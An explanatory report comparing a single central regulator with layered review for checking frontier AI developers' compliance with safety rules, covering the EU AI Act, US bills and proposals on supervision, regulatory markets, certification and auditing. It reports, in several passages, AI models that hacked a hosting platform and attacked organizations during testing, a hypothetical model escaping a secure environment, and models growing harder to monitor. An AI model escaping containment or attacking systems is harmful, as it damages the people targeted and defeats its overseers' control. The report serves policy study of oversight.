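# One central regulator or several tiers of review: how to check that AI developers follow safety rules

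## What a compliance check involves, and the two ways to organize it

A compliance check examines whether a company does what a rule, or its own published safety framework, requires. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes by what they spend on it. Some of the rules are in legislation, above all the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The developers write others themselves in safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a company will test its models for, the results that will make it act, and the precautions it will then take. Three US states have enacted statutes on such frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from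 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Someone has to check whether AI developers follow the rules. A government can give that job to one public body or divide it among several bodies, some of them private. Both arrangements are older than AI. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies did nearly all the work in some and very little in others.

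### One rule, five steps

One rule to check might be a developer's promise, in its framework, to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to finish the test before its own staff start using the model. The promise covers internal use because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing.

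A checker starts by obtaining evidence. For this rule, the evidence is the dated test log, the record of when the first employee or automated system got access to the model, and an identifier for the model version in both records. Nearly all of it is on the developer's own computers, so a checker without a right of access sees only what the developer decides to send.

Next the checker has to test the evidence. The developer may have run the test on an early version, trained the model for another month, and given its staff the later version. Or the summary may report a lower score than the raw outputs support. Rerunning part of the test would expose a wrong score, but to check the dates the checker needs access logs and probably some interviews. ARI wants government examiners both to evaluate models and to inspect companies' practices, because a model evaluation can show that a model crossed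 a danger threshold while the developer did nothing, but only an inspection can show that nobody ran the evaluation.

The checker then makes a finding on whether the developer broke the rule, which can depend on the rule's wording. For example, the checker may have to decide whether running an automated research agent on the model a week before the test was "internal use", or whether a developer tested the model if the test crashed halfway and the developer counted the completed half as a pass. The checker can fail to find a real violation (a miss) or report a violation where there is none (a false alarm).

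If a check reveals a violation, someone has to order a correction. The developer might have to stop its staff from using the model until the test is complete, and change its procedures so that staff cannot use an untested model again. The last step is a penalty, usually a fine, to deter future breaches.

Different bodies can carry out different steps of a compliance check. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, and they leave out correction and punishment. Their division is useful because a private firm with access can do all three steps, whereas ordering a company to withdraw a model, or fining it, takes legal authority. A promise that "independent auditors will check the developers" therefore leaves most of the design undecided.

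### Compliance and adequacy

A developer can pass a compliance check and still be dangerous. Suppose its framework promises a test of forty multiple-choice questions on microbiology, and the developer runs all forty on the right version of the model the day before its staff get access. The developer has complied, whether or not those questions can reveal anything about biological weapons. An adequacy check would address that problem by examining whether the framework itself is good enough. Conversely, a developer could have an excellent framework that its engineers ignore when a deadline approaches.

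A compliance check compares a developer's conduct with an existing text, so two competent checkers with the same records should mostly agree. An adequacy check needs an outside standard of how much safety is enough, and experts disagree about what that standard should be. ARI's proposal makes the same distinction and reserves adequacy checks for the government. Checking only compliance also rewards developers for promising less, because that makes the check easier to pass.

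### One regulator or several tiers

In a single-regulator design, one public body is the only outsider that reaches a finding on compliance, though the developer may have internal auditors and the regulator may hire experts to run tests. In a layered design, two or more tiers review compliance, each with its own staff and its own finding. The lowest tier is often the developer's own audit department. The next may be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses or designates to assess AI developers, and a regulator may sit above that. Some versions add another public body to review the regulator.

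Two systems with the same number of tiers can work very differently, depending on what the upper tier does with the lower tier's work. Suppose an IVO has reported that the biological test took place on time. In a repeat check, the regulator sets the report aside, pulls the logs and examines the developer afresh. In a delegated check, the regulator has assigned the examination to the IVO and normally accepts the result. In a back-check, the regulator redoes a few of the IVO's past examinations to learn how good the IVO is.

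Suppose there are ten developers and five areas of risk, so a full round takes fifty examinations, and the IVOs miss four real violations. With repeat checks, the regulator performs another fifty examinations and could catch all four. With pure delegation, it performs none and cannot catch any. With back-checks on a random tenth of the files, it performs five, and the odds are about two to one that none of those five contains a missed violation. Back-checking is therefore a poor way to catch a particular violation. It is useful because the regulator learns about the IVOs over several rounds, and because the IVOs know that someone may reopen any file. Repeat checks can miss violations too, because a regulator that relies on the same doctored log as the IVO will probably make the same mistake. Failures in which several checks go wrong together because they share a method, data source, supplier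 or incentive are called common-cause failures.

People use the word "layered" for all of these arrangements, so someone can praise the safety of a second reviewer while proposing a scheme in which only one reviewer examines the developer. The telecommunications regime studied by Stein and colleagues works this way. Private auditors collect and judge the security information on radio-frequency devices, and public bodies judge only the auditors. In aviation, by contrast, Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved at every stage of the audit. They found more public involvement where the potential harm to outsiders was greater, where the information was more sensitive, and where a few firms dominated the market. They did not directly measure whether either arrangement catches more violations.

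### Both designs in one law

The AI Act combines a single-regulator design with a layered one. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model, with enforcement centralized for general-purpose models and decentralized for most other AI systems.

The AI Act's *Article 88* gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under this chapter since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, maintains a guide to the Act that sets out the Commission's powers article by article. These powers closely match the five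 steps.

| Step | Provision | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain evidence | Article 91 | Demand documentation and other necessary information |
| Test it | Article 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts |
| Reach a finding | Article 101 | Send the developer preliminary findings and consider its reply |
| Order a correction | Article 93 | Require compliance or risk mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
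| Impose a penalty | Article 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) came into force on 10 August 2026 and give the Commission more power than the table shows. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves). It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can impose interim measures based on prima facie evidence before it opens formal proceedings. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and has a right to see the file.

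A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and employees can use a whistleblower tool. The design still isn't layered, because none of these groups reaches its own finding on whether a developer has complied. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, they work on its behalf, and the Commission makes the finding.

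These developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which shows how a single regulator can assess adequacy and compliance separately. The Commission says in its guidelines that, for developers who follow a code it has assessed as adequate, it will focus on monitoring whether they adhere to it. It therefore assesses the code for adequacy first, and its routine checks of companies are mostly about compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed.

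The other design applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which designates outside assessors, called notified bodies, to examine systems before they reach the market. Notified bodies are often private companies, and they must be independent of the provider they assess. However, Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems. Once a system is on sale, a market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines.

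So the notified body performs something close to a delegated check, and the market surveillance authority can later perform something close to a repeat check, but only if it decides to look. The notifying authority examines the assessors, but designating them for their competence and independence is a weaker test than a back-check, in which the authority would redo some of their work.

This half of the Act has hardly begun to operate. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems inside regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National preparations were already late. Member states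 had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list.

Some oversight has also moved from national authorities to the EU. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this division.

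### What the Commission has done with its powers

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. When those powers took effect, the Commission was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

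Formal requests for information followed in late August. One set, according to Mondaq, concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the documents were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. They included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models.

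In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke publicly about the requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A blog post summarizing that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

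Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months into enforcement, the Commission has announced no finding against a developer, and no order or fine. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties in the Act still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This verification belongs to the second step, and Article 92 gives the Commission the legal power to do it, though it may not have the staff.

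It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. Its duties attach to models that a company places on the EU market, and it has exemptions for research. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest it could, if the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This dispute may determine whether the regulator has anything to check when a promise concerns internal use, like the one about the biological test. ARI's proposal would remove the doubt in American law by defining deployment to include internal use.

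### Where the designs part

Either design can in principle carry a rule through all five steps. One difference between them is the amount of work. Under the EU's arrangement for general-purpose models, one office has to read every reply and, if it doubts a reply, run its own evaluation. Other bodies could take over some of this work, but someone must then select and supervise them, and repeat checks add more work.

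The designs also differ in what happens when a reviewer makes an error. If the AI Office overlooks a skipped test, no other body is responsible for examining the developer again. In a tiered system, the second tier might catch the mistake, but it might also trust the first tier's report, and the developer would then have two clean findings based on a single examination.

The organizations that check developers also need supervision. An IVO that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and a regulator that meets the same companies every week can come to favor them. Either can lead to capture, where a checker serves the interests of the companies it checks. In a layered design, a public body is responsible, at least formally, for supervising the private checkers. A single regulator answers to courts and politicians, who seldom examine test logs themselves.

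Someone must also have the authority to settle disagreements between reviewers. If an IVO reports that the biological test ran on time and the regulator concludes from the same logs that it did not, the developer has to know whose finding is binding and whether it may keep using the model while the dispute is unresolved.

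## The case for one central regulator

A single regulator spares developers from conflicting findings, but most supporters of a strong public regulator care more about having officials who know an AI developer as well as a bank supervisor knows a bank, and who can step in before anything goes wrong.

Peter Wills gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI. The post condenses his paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

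### Supervision on the banking model

Wills defines supervision as the power of public servants to gather information from a company without opening an investigation, together with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, look at new products before launch, and require changes when a pattern worries them. They can begin with informal advice and escalate only if they need to.

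Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that concerned them, and could observe internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

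If a company has promised to run a biological test before internal use, an auditor who visits once a year can discover that staff got the model nine days too early. A supervisor who attends the weekly planning meeting might hear that the test is delayed while the research team still expects the model on Monday. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's paper, quotes a question that bank supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Asking this in time could lead the company to hold the model back until the test is complete, which would prevent the violation.

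Wills prefers giving supervisors discretion to writing a long rulebook, because AI changes fast enough to make detailed rules obsolete and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could build expertise through constant contact with developers, watch for early warnings, and tighten their oversight later. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, also wants governments to gather information now, but he puts reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections first, which need far less than a standing team of supervisors.

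The LessWrong essay gives two reasons why reports might not be enough. First, a company can learn to satisfy a predictable reporting requirement while ignoring its purpose, whereas a supervisor can ask for something unexpected. Second, the most serious future risks will probably arise inside the company, when a developer uses its best models for AI research, so an examination timed to a public release would come too late. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 fit that concern because they happened during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses.

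Such a supervisor would check adequacy as well as compliance. According to the LessWrong essay, bank supervisors mainly assess whether a bank has good processes for managing risk. They examine the bank's data in detail when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank has misled them.

None of this yet shows that there should be only one supervisor. Wills compares supervision with other kinds of regulation, not one supervisor with several, and American bank supervision has three federal agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Comptroller of the Currency. American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision* recounts that Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under President Franklin Roosevelt, wanted the Fed to do the job alone. He eventually made Roosevelt's support for the plan a condition of staying on as chair,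 but the three agencies still share the work.

Some supporters of supervision want independent third parties to share the work with the public body. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) would have them evaluate the models and audit the developers' governance. It would also give AI regulators considerable flexibility and perhaps base some of their staff permanently in developers' offices.

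### From a public supervisor to a single one

The case for a lone regulator therefore needs further arguments. There are five, and they are not equally good.

Only a government can normally force a company to hand over evidence, and only a government decides who may see classified information. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, relies on the second power. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he thinks outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This assumes that a checker needs secret material, which is plausible for weapons. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a radiological device, an evaluator may have to know which steps defeat most amateurs, and governments have good reason to classify such knowledge. But comparing the date of a test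 with an access log requires no clearance. A legislature could also oblige developers to open their records to private checkers, and governments already clear contractors' staff for secret work. The argument shows that the system has to include a public body, but not that this body should be the only checker.

The argument from comparison is stronger. It assumes that a checker who sees only one company cannot tell a normal practice from an alarming one. Banking offers some evidence for this. A post from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics describes how supervisory teams, each assigned to one bank, used to work very independently. The teams applied different standards, and many believed their own bank was above average. After the 2008 financial crisis exposed the problem, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank reorganized their supervision. Supervisors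 now use horizontal examinations more, in which they ask several banks the same question at once.

A supervisor of AI developers that learned early of one of the summer's hacking incidents could have asked every other developer to inspect its test environment that week. A private verifier might have seen only its own client, and its contract would probably have stopped it from warning the client's competitors. An upper-tier regulator that read every verifier's reports could also compare developers, but only through those reports. The banking example is also a warning for supporters of a single regulator, because the inconsistent teams worked inside the same agencies and still did not compare their findings.

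A third worry is that developers will shop for a lenient checker. This assumes that checkers differ in strictness and that developers can choose among them. Banks in the United States have some choice of this kind, because a bank's type of charter determines its main federal supervisor, and a bank can change its charter. One regulator with authority over every developer removes the choice. A rule that a public body assigns each developer's checker would also remove it. The argument therefore counts against a badly designed market of checkers more than against layered designs in general.

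A central regulator's authority also ends at the national border. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, reviews older institutions that AI oversight might copy and finds that the comparison with bank supervisors fails when developers operate across countries. It warns that a laboratory facing a costly stop could move its work beyond the reach of any supervision contract it had signed. Similarly, a single American regulator would prevent a developer from choosing among American checkers, but not from training its next model in another country.

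A central regulator could also make better use of scarce experts. Suppose 60 people can competently evaluate frontier models, and there are five areas of risk. One agency could put 12 people on each area. If the same 60 were split evenly among five verifiers, each verifier would have two or three people per area and would have to develop its own methods. The number of staff needed for supervision looks manageable. According to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so teams of the same size would need between 45 and 120 people in total.

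This argument depends on the supply of experts being fixed, and it may not be. Wills admits that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, though he thinks public service and real decision-making power would attract some talented people. A private verifier could hire others who would not accept a government salary. If so, dividing the work would increase the number of experts doing it.

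Pooling could also save developers some effort. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that a single British regulator for the design of models would reduce the need for confusing, overlapping rules from regulators who each solve the same problem differently. For instance, if a model has to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, the government could make that request once, to the company that built the model. Ritchie's argument is about who writes the rules, but duplicated checks place a similar burden on developers.

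Finally, having one regulator makes it clear who is responsible when a violation goes unnoticed. If the EU's AI Office overlooks a skipped test, nobody has to work out which tier should have found it. Supporters assume that officials will check more carefully if only they can be blamed, and that legislators will find it easier to fix one agency than several. But the regulator can be held responsible only if someone learns of its failure. Supervisors usually promise companies confidentiality in return for cooperation, so the public may not hear of a failure until after an accident.

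Blaming a regulator also requires a definite standard. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes that the American banking agencies have explained how supervision should interact with written rules only in general terms, with references to "safety and soundness". A supervisor can nearly always defend its decision under a standard that vague. It is much easier to show that the regulator missed a violation when a developer has promised to run a particular test by a particular date.

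### What the proposals would create

American politicians have proposed several versions of a central public body to check AI developers. The proposals differ a good deal in how much power the body would have and in whether it would be the only one checking developers.

The weakest of these is already in force, as a voluntary arrangement established by an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

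The order assigns the work to the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, acting through agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). They had until 1 August to design the framework, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. The order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The government therefore learns about a model's capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, but doesn't check compliance.

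Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. He announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before a developer first released a covered model, or deployed a substantially modified one, it would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

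The NSA would have 30 days to check a model, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (2026). After the check, the developer could deploy the model for general use only if it implemented the agency's recommendations. If the agency didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that a backlog would let them deploy models the agency hadn't finished checking.

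The bill comes close to a single-regulator design. Commerce writes the rules, and the NSA is the only outside body that has to examine the model. Developers may hire private testers, whose results could inform the review but would not replace it. The check is narrower than the one Wills wants, because the NSA would examine a model shortly before release, while Wills's supervisors would follow the company all year. MeriTalk describes the trigger as release or deployment, so the review might come months after the developer's own staff had started using the model. In that time, the developer could break its promise about the biological test, and an evaluation of the finished model would not reveal the breach.

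A Senate bill, S.2938, would instead create an evaluation program for advanced AI within the Department of Energy, according to the text on congress.wiki. It would forbid anyone to deploy such a system without meeting the bill's duties for developers, and would fine violators at least $1 million for each day of violation. This bill too would concentrate the outside check in one public body, but its penalty is much clearer than the loss of a release date.

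The most far-reaching proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. Her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, is a legislative framework, not yet a bill. Companies would need a public charter to operate, like national banks, and would have to renew it every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority, financed by charter fees, would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company".

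This looks like the purest form of the bank-style supervisor, but others would also check developers. Certified nonprofits could test systems in use, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements. Inside each company, an independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. If the nonprofits published their own findings, the design would be layered. For companies worth $1 billion or more, which surely include every frontier developer, Congress would grant the charter, giving the most consequential decision to politicians instead of the experts the Authority is supposed to bring together.

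None of these bills or frameworks is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 or better in the Senate. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the outcome uncertain while Republicans hold the White House. One rival proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

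### What Wills concedes

The first drawback of supervision that Wills lists is discretion. Officials who can choose what to investigate and how to respond may be arbitrary or biased, and companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors may also use their powers too vigorously and block useful products. Wills replies that flexibility lets officials match the response to the problem and reward companies for being open. In the full paper, he says governments should use supervision only if nothing else can achieve the objective, if the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and if supervision could actually work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

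The objection has more force for adequacy checks, where officials also choose the standard, than for compliance checks, where they mostly choose where to look. Under Wills's condition, his argument would favor a layered design if it could find violations equally well with less official discretion.

Wills also expects a supervisor's remit to grow, which would add to the burden on companies and distract officials from the worst risks. Experience in banking suggests that this concern is justified. Skinner (2025) argues that the discretion of the American banking agencies kept growing after 2010 mainly because they adopted "financial stability" as their overriding goal. "AI safety" could be interpreted more and more broadly in the same way. Wills proposes a clear legal scope, limited at first to the companies with the most capable systems and to the most serious risks. The LessWrong essay also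 proposes separate regulators for privacy, discrimination and similar concerns, but acknowledges that this would be hard to do.

Wills accepts the risk of capture, in which officials become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. Some of the remedies the essay quotes from his paper would keep a single agency, such as moving supervisors between companies at least every five years. But he also suggests dividing responsibility among overlapping agencies and having other organizations review the supervisors, which would turn a single regulator into a layered design.

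The remaining danger is theft, because a supervisor that can see inside every developer would attract hackers and spies. Wills says it would need robust protection against leaks and deliberate attacks. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reports that the June order attaches similar terms to its voluntary access, including protections for cybersecurity and against insider risk. The NSA's long experience of guarding secrets is one reason to give it the job. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so it might have its own uses for a model that finds flaws in other people's software.

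Giving one regulator access to every model is not obviously more dangerous than spreading access among several checkers. Suppose five developers have one model each, and any checker that holds copies of model weights has a 2% chance each year of having them all stolen. A single regulator holding all five models has a 2% chance of losing them all. If five private verifiers hold one model each, the chance that at least one is stolen is almost 10%, though thieves will rarely get more than one. The average number of stolen models is the same in both cases, but if a single stolen model could cause a catastrophe, the single regulator is safer. If the verifiers hold one model each and a regulator also holds copies of all five, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 11%, and the average number of stolen copies doubles. The real odds are unknown, and a regulator with five models would probably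 attract more determined attackers than a verifier with one.

Under the LessWrong essay's more practical proposal, supervisors who need to study a model's internals would do so at the developer's offices and would not take a copy of the weights. They would still learn which safeguards fail, and attackers would want that information too, but a thief who broke into the regulator would not find the models there.

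## The case for several tiers of review

A public regulator has to recruit experts on government salaries, and its authority ends at the national border. People who favor several tiers of review often start from one of these problems, but they want different things from the extra tiers. Some hope that competing private firms will invent better ways to regulate. Others want an alternative to lawsuits, or a competent outsider to check what developers claim about themselves. A scheme that achieves one of these aims may not help with the others.

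### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most ambitious of these proposals in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops it at length.

Hadfield and Clark think current approaches fail in two ways. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, which they call the technical deficit. Governments therefore leave the details to industry or to standards bodies, where engineers end up making value choices that ought to belong to voters, which they call the democratic deficit. Their example is a 2021 report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization, which treats bias largely as a matter of statistical metrics. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialized regulators decide what counts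 as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome, which can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. The government licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and every company in the field has to buy the services of one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations, and the government audits the private regulator.

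For example, a legislature might require that no model meaningfully help an amateur develop a biological weapon. One private regulator might require a test before the developer's staff can use a model, and visit occasionally to check that the test came first. A rival regulator might install software that keeps the model locked until the test is complete. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce tools like this software, which they call regulatory technologies, and they doubt that the public sector would build them.

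*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* proposes that the government set how well private regulators must achieve public goals, and that they compete only on the cost and efficiency of doing so. The scheme therefore depends on whether the government can tell when a private regulator falls short. It can count cases of bank fraud, but counting is almost useless for rare disasters. Suppose a careful private regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients at 0.1% a year, and a cheaper, lax one lets it rise to 1%. After five years, the careful one has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 95% chance. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licenses, and by then many developers would have moved to the cheaper firm. To distinguish the two, officials would have to examine how each one works, which takes some of the technical skill that the market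 was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every circumstance, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

Some governments also seem able to write technical rules quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. They suggest a one-party state can move faster because it can intervene directly in companies. They also say nobody knows yet how the standard affects the models' quality or cost.

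In a regulatory market, a private regulator could hold licenses in many countries, which would let it work across borders in a way that a national supervisor cannot. One government could also recognize a check that the regulator had carried out in another country. If a developer moved its training abroad, the same regulator might then still oversee it, as long as the new country also required a license.

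### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) borrows much from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary for developers. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies, and a developer could apply to any of them for certification. The private body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for compensation) over harm done by people who misuse its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims could not sue its developer.

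Ball wants this exchange because he thinks lawsuits are already America's default way of governing AI development, and a poor one. Judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first standards of care, in whatever order the cases arrived. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, he says, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate people who are swindled over the phone.

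A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body found that it was not complying. It would also remain liable for its own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, so the protection would probably not have covered the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

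Developers could choose their certifier, so they might all choose the most lenient. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission found that a private body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's license, and every developer certified by that body would immediately lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball concedes that this penalty is blunt and intends it for serious misconduct. It might be too blunt to use if one body had certified most of the industry, because revocation would punish several companies that had done nothing wrong.

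The plan also assumes that developers fear lawsuits. A developer that expects to win its cases has little reason to accept yearly audits. Ball suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for harms below $500 million, or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could try to overturn. He expects some companies would stay out if the protection were weaker.

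In this scheme the private body makes both kinds of judgment. It settles adequacy by deciding what good practice is, and then judges whether the developer follows it. Its customers can leave, so it has some reason to write standards they already meet.

### Auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses less on who writes the rules than on what an outsider has to see before its statement is worth anything. Ball is one of the many co-authors, though the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. It proposes that private auditors verify what developers say about safety and security, and compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would therefore assess both compliance and adequacy.

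An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. The auditor may examine a well-controlled public chatbot but not an internal research model with wider permissions. The finding may become outdated when the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Or the developer may guard its public service carefully but leave the model's weights exposed on another system.

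Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's finding, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The paper gives the cost estimates below with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape notice |
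|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system shows no glaring problems, if the developer's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; about $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the developer did what it said | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
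| AAL-3 (high) | Several years of continuing access; several million dollars a year | Significant safety gaps and undisclosed major training runs are unlikely | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer complied, even if it had been trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

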